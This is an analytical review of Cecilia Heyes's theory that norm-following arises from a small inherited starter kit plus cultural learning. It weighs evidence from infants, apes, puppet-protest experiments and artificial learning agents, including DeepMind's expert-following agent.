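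The evidence for an inborn preference for voices is weaker. Heyes cites a 2007 study by Vouloumanos and Werker, in which newborns sucked harder to hear speech than to hear synthetic sounds with a similar pitch contour and mix of frequencies. Melody and tone therefore don't account for the preference. But a fetus can hear during the last months of pregnancy, and the voice it hears most is its mother's. A newborn has already had a long exposure to speech, which by Heyes's own test is wealth of the stimulus. The experiment also doesn't show whether newborns would prefer speech to the call of another animal.

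Heyes keeps other supposed adaptations for listening out of the kit. According to *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology*, a critical review of her book by Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019), she denies that baby talk is a biological adaptation and thinks adults learn to use it because they find that babies prefer high-pitched sounds. But the babies' preference then needs an explanation, and it may have to go into the kit.

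In sucking experiments, the baby usually sucks on a dummy connected to a sensor, and a strong enough suck plays a sound. The method works only if newborns will make an effort to cause something. Heyes includes this tendency in her kit as the pleasure of making things happen. She writes that there are "signs" that it is both inborn and exaggerated in humans, and cites one paper, by Floccia, Christophe and Bertoncini in 1997, about what makes the sucking method work. Experiments on human newborns could show that the tendency is inborn, but showing that it is exaggerated requires a comparison with other animals, and many animals will press a lever just to switch on a light.

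Adults seem to care about getting a response. A person who imitates you is also responding to you, and Heyes cites her work with Catmur, which separated the two and found that the response, not the resemblance, made people feel warm towards the other person. But adults have had decades to learn that responsive people are worth having around, so this is weak evidence of what they were born with. Heyes also suggests that evolution may have increased the activity of oxytocin, a signalling molecule in the brain. She adds that genes have been modifying oxytocin for 700 million years, a history that humans share with many other animals.

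### Friendliness read from skulls

Heyes bases her claim that people are more tolerant than their primate ancestors largely on evidence from bones. Over the last 200,000 years human skulls have become more like those of women, a change that Cieri and colleagues called "craniofacial feminization" in 2014. Domesticated animals, such as dogs, also differ from their wild relatives in head shape and temperament. Heyes takes this evidence together as a sign that androgens, the hormones that include testosterone, became less active in humans. She thinks genetic selection favoured this because calmer people started and provoked fewer fights.

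The argument holds only if the skulls reflect hormones, the hormones reflect aggression, and genes caused the change. If each of these were 80% likely, given the ones before it, the whole chain would be about 51% likely. Skulls can also change for reasons unrelated to temperament. Nichols and colleagues mention the control of fire, which on one account reshaped the jaws and chewing muscles of early humans. That happened too long ago to explain changes in skulls over the last 200,000 years, but it shows why face shape is weak evidence of temperament.

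Even if every step of the argument holds, it compares people with earlier people, not with living apes. It also leaves open why selection favoured calmness. If groups already punished violent men, that would have favoured the genes of peaceful ones. Greater tolerance would then be partly a genetic response to norms, as Chudek and Henrich would expect, and not only a precondition for them.

### Self-control and working memory

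Heyes's case that genes enlarged human executive function is mostly anatomical too. The prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in executive function, is disproportionately larger in humans than in chimpanzees and has more connections with evolutionarily older parts of the brain. In a commentary printed with Heyes's précis, Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel argued that she should have classed executive functions as gadgets.

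Braem and Hommel apply Heyes's reasoning about imitation to executive functions. She called imitation a gadget partly because training can strengthen or even reverse it, and partly because it is tied to particular parts of the body. Executive functions behave in the same way. Most people would rather repeat a task than switch to a new one, but experimenters can greatly reduce or abolish this tendency by rewarding switches or making them more frequent. How well people refocus after a confusing signal depends on whether they are still using the same limbs. Brain-training programmes improve the skills they train but rarely any others. Braem and Hommel add that parents considerably influence how these functions develop, and that young East Asian children often do better on tests of them than Western children.

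None of this excludes an inherited advantage, just as people inherit a good deal of their strength even though muscles respond to training. Twin studies and similar research suggest that executive functions are partly heritable, which Braem and Hommel accept. They point out that the ability to acquire language is heritable too, and Heyes counts language as a gadget. They suggest that people might inherit the brain's supply of dopamine, on which executive functions depend, or a general capacity to form associations.

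They also doubt that humans are as far ahead of other primates as most people assume. They cite a 2007 experiment by Inoue and Matsuzawa in which a young chimpanzee beat human adults at recalling where numerals had briefly appeared on a screen. The chimpanzee had trained with numerals for a long time, and remembering positions for a few seconds is only a small part of working memory, so the experiment doesn't show that chimpanzees have better memory overall. Carruthers has argued that the two species have comparable capacities.

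Other experiments compared people with baboons on a computer task that needed no language. Baboons, children and semi-nomadic adults from northern Namibia were all better than North American adults at dropping a learned strategy for a better one. The genes that separate people from baboons can't explain why adults in Namibia and North America differ. Habit or schooling is a likelier explanation, and it may also affect people's results on many of the tests where they seem superior.

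Heyes accepted most of this. She now finds it plausible that humans have better executive functions only because they have better associative learning and a great deal of social experience in childhood. Her one immediate reservation was that wild animals also have some executive function, and she wondered how they could get enough of the right social interaction to develop it. This change of mind may explain why her article on norms leaves self-control out of the kit.

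If Braem and Hommel are right, self-control no longer belongs in the kit. A child would then have to learn to hold back from grabbing much as she learns to share, and faster associative learning would have to make both possible. But faster associative learning is the part of the kit for which Heyes offers the least evidence. To support a human advantage in it, she cites a study of long-term memory in baboons and pigeons and a work on how conditioned responses come to depend on their setting, neither of which compares people with apes.

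### Apes raised by people

Apes raised by people have human teachers but not human genes, so studies of them are the nearest thing to an experiment on the whole kit. Claudio Tennie, who studies ape behaviour, reviewed these studies in another commentary on Heyes's précis. Apes without such an upbringing consistently fail to imitate in controlled tests where copying an action is the only way to succeed. After training or a human upbringing, some apes do imitate, though often only to a limited extent, and their brains develop structures for it that other apes lack. Tennie concludes that people can lend apes the gadget of imitation, and Heyes said she loved the idea.

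He then asks whether apes can pass the gadget on. In one study that came close to testing this, a ten-month-old chimpanzee, Loulis, joined four chimpanzees who had learned signs from people. For 63 months the human staff were supposed to use no more than seven signs in front of him, though they broke this rule about 40 times. His observers reported that he came to use 51 signs. Washoe, one of the older chimpanzees, had reportedly mastered 85 at 36 months.

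Tennie later analysed recordings of the group and couldn't find any sign that Loulis had clearly learned from the other chimpanzees. The older chimpanzees still used between 38 and 55 signs, but Loulis used four. Two were gestures that chimpanzees make anyway, and another was reaching out a hand towards things, which captive chimpanzees often do without language training. The fourth resembled a gesture from chimpanzee play, and people had also made that sign to him. Loulis also answered a sign with the same sign only about a quarter as often as the older chimpanzees did.

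Human teaching makes apes better at copying, as Heyes would expect if the ability comes mostly from culture. But it doesn't bring them to the level of children, and they don't learn enough to teach other apes. This is good evidence that people inherit something that apes don't, though it doesn't show what, because apes and people differ in every part of the kit at once, and in their hands and vocal tracts as well.

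The result is also harder to interpret because Loulis was one animal with four companions, who had learned signs by methods developed for teaching people. A heavily human upbringing tends to harm apes, which is why Tennie thinks nobody should repeat such studies. The reports he reviews are about signs and copying, so they don't show whether a chimpanzee who had lived with rules would keep them when alone or scold another chimpanzee for breaking them.

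Wild chimpanzees do better at social learning than the failures in the laboratory might suggest. Andrew Whiten, also commenting on Heyes, described an experiment in which researchers offered two wild communities logs containing honey. The chimpanzees who already used sticks as tools got the honey out efficiently with sticks. Those who usually soaked up liquids with chewed leaves tried leaves and did worse. If each community had learned its habit from its elders, chimpanzees have at least the beginnings of tradition without help from people. Heyes agrees that animals inherit behaviour through social learning but doesn't think their traditions accumulate as human culture does.

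### Dogs, and children who develop differently

Dogs descend from wolves, and people have bred them for tameness, which is a version of the change that Heyes infers from human skulls. Most dogs like human company, and they also get years of praise and scolding. They learn not to climb on the sofa, and some stay off it when the room is empty. This counts as compliance on Heyes's behavioural definition, although dogs do not say what ought to be done.

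Dogs don't clearly show that friendliness is enough for compliance and that the rest of norm-following requires something else. Breeders chose them for obedience, herding and guarding as well as friendliness, so their good behaviour may depend partly on abilities outside the kit. Their failures are also hard to interpret, because dogs differ from children in memory, self-control and attention, and have no language.

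People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, lack a small stretch of chromosome 7. Many are strikingly sociable from early childhood and eagerly approach strangers. Their warmth often gets them into difficulty because they miss the unspoken rules about whom to approach and how, which suggests that a liking for company isn't the main thing children need to learn norms. But the missing genes usually cause learning difficulties too, so the condition strengthens one part of the kit while weakening another. It can't show how much a child whose learning was unaffected would gain from being more sociable.

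Autism might seem to be the opposite case. If it began with a missing interest in faces, it would show what happens to a child without that part of the kit. Nichols and colleagues point out that autistic people have difficulties with joint attention, in which two people knowingly attend to the same thing together, and with learning language, taking another person's perspective and inferring other people's mental states. They don't list difficulty keeping rules.

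The evidence from infancy doesn't clearly show such a beginning. *Scaffolded reaching experiences encourage grasping activity in infants at high risk for autism* reports how much longer infants looked at faces than at toys. For 15 infants at high risk of autism, the average difference divided by the spread of individual scores was 0.48, a preference for faces that just failed to reach statistical significance. For four low-risk groups, which had received different kinds of training, the results were 0.75, 0.63, 0.35 and 0.05. The high-risk infants were therefore in the middle of the range, and training seems to have mattered at least as much as risk. The samples were small, and the high-risk and low-risk infants watched screens of different sizes. High-risk infants also often turn out not to be autistic.

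Babies born with dense cataracts see almost nothing, including faces, until surgeons remove the cataracts. Maurer reports that their vision develops differently afterwards, even when they are treated within the first few months. Early visual experience is evidently needed to set up the brain for later refinement. An inborn preference for faces can do little for a baby who can't see them. But cataracts also block edges, colours and movement, so any later difficulties these children have with faces can't be attributed only to not having seen faces.

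### Whether small differences could add up

Nichols and colleagues doubt that any list like Heyes's could be long enough, and joint attention is their main example. Babies develop it at around a year, and the review describes it as a hub for the development of language, perspective-taking and mindreading. Heyes discusses it only briefly. She explains it as she explains gaze-following, by reward learning that starts from the preference for faces, and adds that pointing tends to make adults do what babies want. Nichols and colleagues ask why apes don't have joint attention if associative learning works the same way in apes and people. They suspect, like Tomasello, that people inherit some special capacity for relating to one another.

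Heyes could answer that differences of degree multiply. If a human baby watches faces twice as much as an ape baby, has twice as many adults willing to play with it, and learns twice as much from each encounter, it will learn eight times as much from other people in the same time, without having any new kind of ability. If newborn apes share the bias towards faces, the human baby will learn only four times as much. An ape in a human home also has willing adults, so it should get some of the way to human skills and then stop. Apes raised by people did get some of the way with imitation. That fits Heyes's answer, but it fits equally well with the idea that apes lack a capacity for sharing attention and that training can partly make up for this.

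More broadly, the reviewers call Heyes's theory "other-blind" because it describes dealings between people as chains of stimulus and response, and so leaves out the relationship between them. They note that babies already smile and coo at others at two months. Most laboratory studies find that babies of this age don't look longer at pictures of faces, so the picture tests may be a poor measure of how much babies care about people. Heyes can explain the cooing by the pleasure of getting a response. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give two-month-olds a machine that answered every coo as promptly as a parent does. If babies only want a response, they should coo to the machine about as happily as to the parent. If they still preferred the parent, Nichols and colleagues would have the better case, provided the machine looked and sounded enough like a person to trigger the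 biases Heyes already accepts.

They also say Heyes neglects genes. They cite a study of more than 200 genes involved in brain development, which found that selection had changed these genes faster in humans than in macaques, rats and mice. The finding fits Heyes's theory reasonably well, because larger capacities for learning and memory might take many genetic changes. But the study doesn't show what the changes did, and because it compared humans with monkeys and not with apes, some of them may have happened before humans and chimpanzees separated.

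Finally, Nichols and colleagues think that any account of human learning must include the kind of interaction between genes and culture that Chudek and Henrich describe. In *Testing cognitive gadgets*, Heyes replies to other critics who made this argument. She argues that embracing genetic accommodation, the process by which genes come to adjust a trait that first arose through experience, would leave research on the origins of human thinking with no empirical constraints. Her worry is reasonable, because a theory that allows any mixture of genes and culture is hard to prove wrong. But it is a reason to demand evidence for each proposed mixture, not to conclude that the parts of the kit involve no such mixture.

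### How well supported each part is

The preference for face-like patterns is the best supported part of the kit. Several laboratories have found it in newborns, before they have had any chance to learn it. It also seems the part humans are most likely to share with other animals. Heyes cites one study each for the preference for speech and the pleasure in controlling events, and neither study shows a difference from apes. She infers greater tolerance from skulls and greater self-control mainly from the size and connections of the prefrontal cortex, but she has partly given up the claim about self-control.

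The remaining part of the kit is faster and larger associative learning. Her theory now depends on this more than on any other part, and she supports it mainly by extrapolating from other animals. The evidence from Loulis and his companions makes it very likely that human infants inherit some advantage in learning from others. A direct test of associative learning would teach young children and young apes of similar experience the same arbitrary associations, with no people involved, and count how many trials each needed.

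## Whether general learning explains norm-following

An inherited advantage in learning from others may not be enough to make a child follow norms. Heyes thinks ordinary learning leads a small child to follow norms, and to scold people who break them, well before the child thinks of them as norms. Many of Heyes's opponents think small children already understand that there are right and wrong ways to do things. The experiments most relevant to this disagreement involve a puppet that makes mistakes.

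Most of these experiments appeared before Heyes published her account, so she had little chance to predict their results. An old result can still support her account, but only if the opposite result would have counted against it.

### Correcting a puppet

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German daycare centres. An adult showed each child a made-up game called "daxing", in which she used a wooden bat to push a block across a polystyrene board into a gutter. She also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. The child then had a turn. Next, a puppet called Max, worked by a second adult, said he was going to dax, then tipped the board.

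In the control version, the adult did both things without naming a game or treating either as a mistake. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, and tipped the board as before. If children simply disliked seeing the board tipped, they should have objected equally in both versions.

The children objected more when Max had said he was daxing. Some gave him orders, such as "Take the stick!" Others said things like "No! It does not go like this!", which the researchers counted as normative protest because it refers to a right way of playing. Only the three-year-olds made normative protests reliably more often when Max had made a mistake. The two-year-olds mostly gave orders. Children who readily corrected Max's practical mistakes during a warm-up also protested more later, so some of the silent children may just have been shy.

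In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds first built things with blocks in the usual way. They then learned a game called daxing, in which they threw one block like a die and, if it landed blue side up, could put another block through a matching hole in a wall. Max came in and started building, having said either that he would dax too or that he would rather build. The three-year-olds protested far more when he had said he would dax. The average gap between the two versions was about 1.5 times the spread of the individual children's gaps, compared with about 0.5 times among two-year-olds who played a simpler game.

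Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested whether children infer norms without being taught them. Each of their two experiments had 48 three-year-olds. A woman pulled odd objects out of a bag, laughed at them and did something pointless, such as dragging a piece of bark towards herself with a hooked branch. For some children she did this as a demonstration. Others saw a stranger at the next table do it, either on purpose or by accident with an "Oops!" A puppet then got much the same result in a different way. In the second experiment the objects came from a rubbish bag, so that nothing suggested they had a proper use. Each child did four such tasks, and the table gives the average number of tasks in which children protested.

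| Where the objects came from | Demonstration for the child | Stranger, on purpose | Stranger, by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| A rubbish bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Schmidt and his co-workers concluded that three-year-olds are "promiscuous normativists", who see one deliberate act and infer a rule that nobody holds. The study's scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they count orders, silent demonstrations of the method the children saw first, and complaints to the adult such as "He does it differently!" along with talk of right and wrong. A child can do any of the first three without thinking that the puppet, Max, has broken a rule. The children also let the puppet carry on most of the time.

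Younger children also intervene. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, first tested 60 infants. With half, an adult introduced a named game and said she would show how it goes. With the rest, she shrugged and wondered aloud what the objects were. She then did the same thing with the objects in both cases. The infants corrected and directed a puppet more after the named game. A second experiment, which contrasted how "we" do something with one person's preference, found the same pattern. The researchers think infants of this age expect a particular partner to do what "you and I" do, and only later come to think about what everyone should do, so they don't credit infants with an understanding of social norms.

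### A broken rule or an unpleasant surprise

Heyes explains this, like other early norm enforcement, by reward learning and unpleasant surprise. The child copies the adult because copying has often brought smiles, and when the puppet does something else, she doesn't get the approval or warm feeling she expected. She says "No!", "Stop!" and "must" because she has learned that these "pushy words" change what people do.

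Heyes also doubts that the children had any reason to infer a rule. They saw one person do something once, and nobody showed approval. If they were really commenting on a norm, she writes, their sense of norms would be "perverted rather than promiscuous". This is a good objection to the experiments with the bark and the rubbish bag, but it doesn't apply to daxing, because there the adult named the game and treated one way of playing it as a mistake.

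The control conditions rule out surprise as an explanation if surprise only means that the puppet did something unfamiliar. Children in both versions of the first daxing experiment had seen the adult tip the board. In the second experiment, Max was building with blocks, as the children had just done. Children who watched the stranger saw her action and the puppet's alternative equally often whether she acted on purpose or by accident, but they protested three or four times as much when she acted on purpose.

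But Heyes could give a better version of her explanation. The processes she describes register how often something has happened *in similar circumstances*, and what Max says is part of the circumstances. A child who has heard "daxing" while people put blocks through holes will expect the same when Max says he'll dax. If he says he'll build, she expects building. So she is surprised in only one case, although he does the same thing in both. A similar explanation might work for the stranger. Children may copy a deliberate act more than an accident when their own turn comes, which would make the deliberate act more familiar, and an "Oops!" usually means that something has gone wrong.

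This version comes close to what Rakoczy and colleagues mean by understanding a game, because the child now treats the same act differently depending on what Max claims to be doing. The two sides still differ over whether she only expects him to act a certain way or requires him to. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, compare an ordinary expectation to a weather forecast, which is meant to match the world. A forecaster who gets it wrong changes the forecast, whereas someone who sees a norm broken keeps the norm and tries to change what the person does.

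By that standard, a child who shouts at Max seems to be requiring something, but she might also be trying to end an unpleasant surprise as quickly as she can, as she might press a button to restart a toy that has stopped. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, add that people use norms to evaluate one another. Showing that children like Max less afterwards wouldn't be enough to establish that they are evaluating him by a norm, because Heyes expects them to be cooler towards anyone who surprises them.

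Her account has the most trouble explaining what the three-year-olds said. A child who only wanted Max to stop could have just said "Stop!", but many of them made a general statement about how the game is played. She could reply that adults say such things when they correct children, and that children repeat what works. That is plausible for a stock phrase, but it would be less plausible if children made up their own reasons, or explained the rule to a puppet who had done nothing wrong and only asked how to play.

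### How to tell them apart

Heyes proposes two experiments. In the first, children would see the puppet's method as often as the adult's before the test. If they protest out of surprise, they should protest less as the puppet's method becomes more familiar. In the second, an experimenter would first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general learning explains their protests, they should then object when the puppet copies the adult. Heyes thinks neither change should matter much if children have grasped a rule.

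Both tests could prove her account wrong, which is to her credit. The block-building experiment already comes close to the first test, and in it the children protested against a very familiar act. To save her account, she has to count familiarity separately for each announcement. An experimenter could test this by having Max say that he will dax and then build, ten times, while nobody reacts. If the child's surprise shrank by a fifth each time, only about a tenth of it would be left at the end, and the child's protests should fade with it. A child who thought Max was breaking a rule would have no such reason to stop. The child might also stop because she is bored, so the experimenter should then bring in a new puppet who says and does the same thing. If she had only been bored with Max, she should protest again.

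The second test is less decisive than Heyes suggests. A child who gets a sticker every time she does the opposite of an adult may conclude that doing the opposite is the rule of the game. She would then object to a puppet that copied the adult, because it had broken that rule. If she still objected to puppets that didn't copy, a few minutes of stickers may have been too little to outweigh years of reward for copying.

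Heyes offers a brain-wave study as tentative support for her view. Preschool children watched an adult tear a page out of a library book, and some protested. When the children later looked at pictures of people doing harm, the protesters differed from the others in an early brain response linked to perception and attention. Heyes takes this to mean that protest depends on quick, automatic processes. But Sripada and Stich's norm mechanism is also quick and automatic, so the study doesn't favour either account.

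Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) also question the method in *Young children's protest*, asking what it can and cannot tell us about early understanding of norms. The small kit is compatible with the protest experiments, but it did not predict their most interesting result, that children object to an act in one context and accept it in another. The order in which the behaviours appear fits Heyes's expectation that children enforce norms before they talk about them. It is equally consistent with the expectation of Tomasello's group that children begin with demands on a partner and move on to general rules.

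### Helpers and hinderers

Six-month-olds can't protest when a puppet breaks a rule, so researchers have watched which characters they reach for. In a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, babies of six to ten months saw a red circle with googly eyes try to climb a slope. Sometimes a yellow triangle came up against it and the two moved to the top. At other times a blue square met it and the two moved to the bottom. Given a choice between the triangle and the square, the babies tended to reach for the triangle, the "helper". Ten-month-olds also looked longer when the circle later approached the square, the "hinderer", as if this surprised them.

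Bloom concluded that babies are drawn to goodness in others. If so, children inherit something much closer to a moral sense than a liking for smiles is. But Heyes reports that a flaw in the experiment's design went unnoticed for five years. The circle bounced attractively when it reached the top with the helper, a triangle, while the hinderer's scenes involved a collision. Babies could have come to like the triangle because it appeared with the bounce. Other laboratories have also had trouble replicating the result, finding the preference in only 37% of their experiments.

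Even a solid preference for helpers at six months wouldn't have refuted the small kit. By that age, people have fed, lifted and comforted a baby all her life, and she could have learned to like what looks like help. Heyes cites computer models in which ordinary associative learning produces the preference, and a study of infants' brain activity suggesting that they choose the helper by the same mechanisms that make them approach or avoid objects. Schmidt and Rakoczy, who are on the other side of the argument about protest, object more generally that we can't tell from measures such as looking times and choices between characters whether an infant thinks someone *ought* to help or merely expects it.

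So the small-kit account could be right whether or not babies really prefer helpers. The poor record of replication removes one of the better-known arguments for a richer inheritance, but it isn't evidence that babies start without the preference, because googly-eyed shapes may be a bad way to test for it. Testing newborns would be a harder test of Heyes's account, since they have hardly had time to learn the value of help. Researchers would still have to rule out that newborns were just attracted to some kind of movement, as the older babies may have been attracted to the bounce.

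### Treating the common as right

The small kit does better at explaining how people judge unusual behaviour. Roberts and colleagues told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group commonly listen to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else and explained this with phrases such as "that's not allowed", although nobody had told them that the group had a rule.

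Heyes counts this, too, against a mechanism that stores only what a group approves. On her account the same early processes deal with familiar things and with rewarded things, so one should affect the other. Bear and Knobe's experiment with the stagnar, the invented hunting tool, shows how this could work. Suppose that a person likes a stagnar less the further its length *x* is from the usual length *M*, and also the further it is from the best length for hunting, *G*. One simple way to write this is:

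liking = −*a*(*x* − *M*)² − *b*(*x* − *G*)²

The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each distance matters. The length she likes best is (*aM* + *bG*)/(*a* + *b*), a weighted average of the usual and the best. If most stagnars are 50 centimetres long, the best are 70 and the two distances matter equally, she will choose 60. If the usual length matters three times as much, she will choose 55. The people in the experiment did blend the usual and the best, but a person who judged only by a store of approved lengths would have *a* = 0 and choose 70.

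This is the closest the small kit comes to a real prediction, although Heyes drew the connection after the experiments. It would be a problem for her account if people, from an early age, strictly distinguished what is usual from what is approved.

Her opponents can explain the children's remarks about music in another way. What most people do is often a good clue to what they require, so a child who is looking for rules ought to pay attention to it. Suppose she begins by thinking there is a 20% chance that a group has a rule about music. If there is a rule, 95% of members will listen to the approved kind, and if there isn't, half will listen to it anyway. She then meets five members, all of whom listen to it. The chance that there is a rule is now:

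(0.2 × 0.95⁵) / (0.2 × 0.95⁵ + 0.8 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.86

She could sensibly say that the sixth member isn't allowed to listen to something else. A specialised norm detector could make this inference just as well as a general learner.

Reactions to animals are harder to explain this way. According to Heyes, children and adults also disapprove of animals that behave unusually for their species. Tigers have no customs to break, so a detector for rules among people shouldn't react to an unusual tiger. A general discomfort with the unusual would explain the reactions to both people and animals. A nativist could reply that the detector misfires on animals, but Heyes would ask when that mistake was ever useful.

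The protest experiments complicate the general-learning explanation, because three-year-olds didn't treat everything common as right. They had just been building with blocks and still objected when Max built at the wrong moment. Heyes accepts that people sometimes separate the usual from the right, and attributes this partly to culture. If three-year-olds can already do it, then on her account they must learn it from their culture by that age, unless their objections came from surprise alone.

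In his commentary on Heyes's article, Knobe refined her account by suggesting that people may have a single hybrid idea of how things are and how they ought to be, rather than two separate ideas that sometimes get mixed up. Heyes welcomes this and says she would expect to find such hybrids in other animals too. Researchers could test this by teaching monkeys the usual size of a fruit and the tastiest size. If the monkeys then treated a size in between as the standard, the result would support her in a way that no study of people can.

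### Agreement as a reward

If approval teaches children norms in the way that food teaches a rat to press a lever, agreeing with other people should have some of the same effects in the brain as food. Klucharev and colleagues (2009) and several later groups have looked for this in adults. Participants judge things such as the attractiveness of a face or the quality of a piece of music, and after each judgement the experimenter tells them whether other people agreed. Heyes reports that agreement activates the brain's reward system, while disagreement activates areas that respond to punishments such as electric shocks.

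The 2022 dopamine study she cites, by Rybicki and colleagues, fits the same pattern, since people used the same mechanisms to learn both a group's preferences and which box earned points.

We should expect these results if the small kit is right, and it would have been some evidence against the kit if agreement had not affected the reward system. But the results are very weak evidence about what is inherited. Money also activates the reward system, and nobody is born wanting money. Adults have spent decades learning that agreeing with people benefits them, so agreement may have become rewarding in the same way. Byrnes, who thinks the wish for approval is innate, would also expect it to work through the brain's ordinary reward signals. Sripada and Stich's database of norms also has to motivate people somehow, and it could well use the same system.

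The studies also concern a group's tastes, not its requirements. Heyes replies that people don't separate what is common from what is right, so a study of one is partly a study of the other. That reply is only as strong as the evidence about music and stagnars. Scanning people while they learned what a group forbids would be a better test.

She has further evidence that norms draw on general learning. Adults who play games with robots show the same biases when they learn new norms from them as when they learn about someone's character. These shared biases are evidence against a mechanism used only for norms, but not against one used only for learning about people, which Tomasello might accept.

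The other evidence concerns psychopaths, who have trouble with moral judgement and are more likely than others to behave antisocially. Heyes cites research showing that their general learning is also impaired. If norms depended on a mechanism of their own, it could fail while other learning stayed intact, so the combination favours her view somewhat. But psychopathy may damage both a separate norm mechanism and general learning. It may also weaken the feelings that drive learning. If psychopaths care less about frowns, they will learn less from them, whether people inherit or acquire a liking for approval.

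### Working out moral rules

General learning can be more complex than a rat's. In Shaun Nichols's models, which he and his colleagues combine with experiments on people, the learner reasons about which rule best explains the examples she has seen. Heyes lists three features of morality that such a learner could pick up. People tend to read a rule as forbidding an act and not an outcome, to assume that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed, and to react differently when someone breaks a moral rule than when someone breaks a convention.

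A child could learn that a rule is about acts without being told so and without an inborn preference for such rules. Suppose a father scolds his daughter for putting toys on the stairs. The rule might be that she mustn't *put* toys there, or that she mustn't *let* toys be there, in which case she should also pick up her brother's. Suppose that under the second rule, half of her scoldings would be for leaving her brother's toys where they are. If she gets four scoldings, the probability that all are for putting toys down is 1 under the first rule and ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16, under the second. If she began by thinking the two rules equally likely, then after four such scoldings she should be about 94% sure that only putting is forbidden.

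This helps Heyes against the argument from grammar, but it doesn't show that the small kit is enough. The girl already understands the difference between doing something and letting it happen, and she knows her father is scolding her for what she did. Nichols's learner inherits the concepts she needs to understand this, whereas Heyes's child has to build them with help from other people.

Some of this knowledge arrives early. Rakoczy and colleagues cite experiments in which infants of 14 to 18 months copied an adult's deliberate actions but not her accidental ones. Heyes must argue either that the infants were responding to cues such as a confident manner or an "Oops!", or that infants learn something about intentions before they can hold much of a conversation. Otherwise she would have to add the concept of intention to the starter kit.

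Her account suggests a way to check. If children need help from their culture to understand intentions, they should be slower to read rules as about actions in places where adults seldom talk about what people mean to do. Researchers could compare children in the United States with children on Nguna, where many teenagers fail the standard test of mindreading. That test measures whether a child understands false beliefs, and a child could understand intentions without passing it, so the comparison would need a separate test of intentions. If the Nguna children did poorly on the intentions test but drew the distinction between putting and letting at the same age as American children, then either drawing it doesn't require a concept of intention or the distinction comes from somewhere other than talk.

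## Whether artificial agents with a small kit learn norms

Researchers can use simulations to test whether a short list of ingredients is enough to produce a behaviour, which they usually can't do with experiments on children. No one can raise a child without a working memory, or without adults, to see whether she still learns to share. A programmer can do the equivalent to an artificial agent, a program that perceives a world, acts in it and learns from the results. The programmer also knows exactly what the agent started with.

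The answer holds only for the world in which the agent learned, and it doesn't show that children learn the same way. A pocket calculator and a schoolgirl both get 84 when they add 36 and 48, but the calculator adds in binary and she doesn't. As Heyes accepts, a model in which general learning produces norms shows how children could acquire them, not how they do.

Models of the rival view have the same limit. *Punish and Voice* describes a simulation whose programmers wrote a norm psychology into the agents. Each agent can pay into a common pot, and its decision depends partly on what it stands to gain and partly on how salient the norm of paying is, which changes as it sees what the others do. The simulation copies a laboratory game, to check that the agents' results resembled people's. A resemblance would make the built-in norm psychology plausible, but agents with only general learning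 might produce similar results, which would make Heyes's view plausible too.

Researchers learn more from models when they remove one ingredient at a time and see what the agent can no longer do, a procedure called ablation. Each result still applies to only one learning algorithm in one world, and a better algorithm might manage without the missing ingredient. An agent's failure may therefore reflect only the methods of the time, while its success stays valid as AI improves.

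### Following someone's gaze

Some of the simplest models are about attention. Heyes cites Triesch and colleagues (2006) to support her view that gaze-following grows out of a preference for faces. She says gaze-following requires informative glances from adults, and that eye contact must bring social rewards more often than seeing averted eyes does.

The formula for the value of sharing shows why the adult's behaviour matters. Suppose a baby finds something interesting 60% of the time when he looks where his mother has just looked, and 20% of the time when he looks elsewhere. If finding something interesting counts as 1, the value of following her gaze will settle at about 0.6 and the value of looking elsewhere at about 0.2, so he will learn to follow her gaze. If she mostly looks at a phone he can't see, both values will be about 0.2 and he will have no reason to prefer either.

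The 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman also learns where people are looking, but it starts with a detector for one thing making another move. Since a simulated infant can learn a similar skill from either starting point, we can't tell from the models which one real infants use. Gaze-following is also not close to a norm, because a child who notices what adults notice still has to learn what they approve of.

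### Following an expert

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to produce a more general ability to learn from others. They trained an agent to pick up a route by watching another player. They cite Heyes's book and adopt the hypothesis that this ability is a cognitive gadget. They also call their list of ingredients a "starter kit", though not in quite the same sense as Heyes.

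The agent moves around a simulated landscape with hills, obstacles and several coloured spheres. It gets a point for entering the spheres in the right order and loses a point for entering a wrong one. The computer picks the order at random for each task, and the reverse order also works. With *n* spheres, the chance of guessing a right order is 2/(*n* − 1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. Another player, the expert, knows the order and is a simple hand-written program during training. The agent gets no points for copying the expert, staying near it or pleasing it.

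Copying the expert can still increase the agent's reward, because the expert's movements reveal something the agent can't see. Bhoopchand and colleagues show by a short argument that reinforcement learning would never teach an agent to copy in a simple world where it could see everything that affected its reward and the expert had no influence on that reward. Watching someone is useful only if they know something you don't, which is nearly always the case for children.

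Besides a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, the kit has five ingredients:

- a memory, so that the agent can use what it saw earlier
- an expert to watch
- dropout, meaning that the expert vanishes and reappears at random during training
- attention training, in which the network has to estimate where the other player is, and the training corrects the estimate
- varied tasks, which become harder as the agent improves and easier if it falls behind

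To measure how much the agent gets from the expert, the team used this formula:

*T* = ½(*F* − *S*)/*E* + ½(*H* − *S*)/*E*

*E* is the expert's score. *F* is the agent's score when the expert stays throughout, *H* its score when the expert leaves halfway, and *S* its score when it is alone. An agent that ignores the expert has a *T* of about 0. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores *E* when the expert stays, half of *E* when the expert leaves halfway, and 0 when alone, so *T* is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. If the agent also remembers the route, *T* is close to 1.

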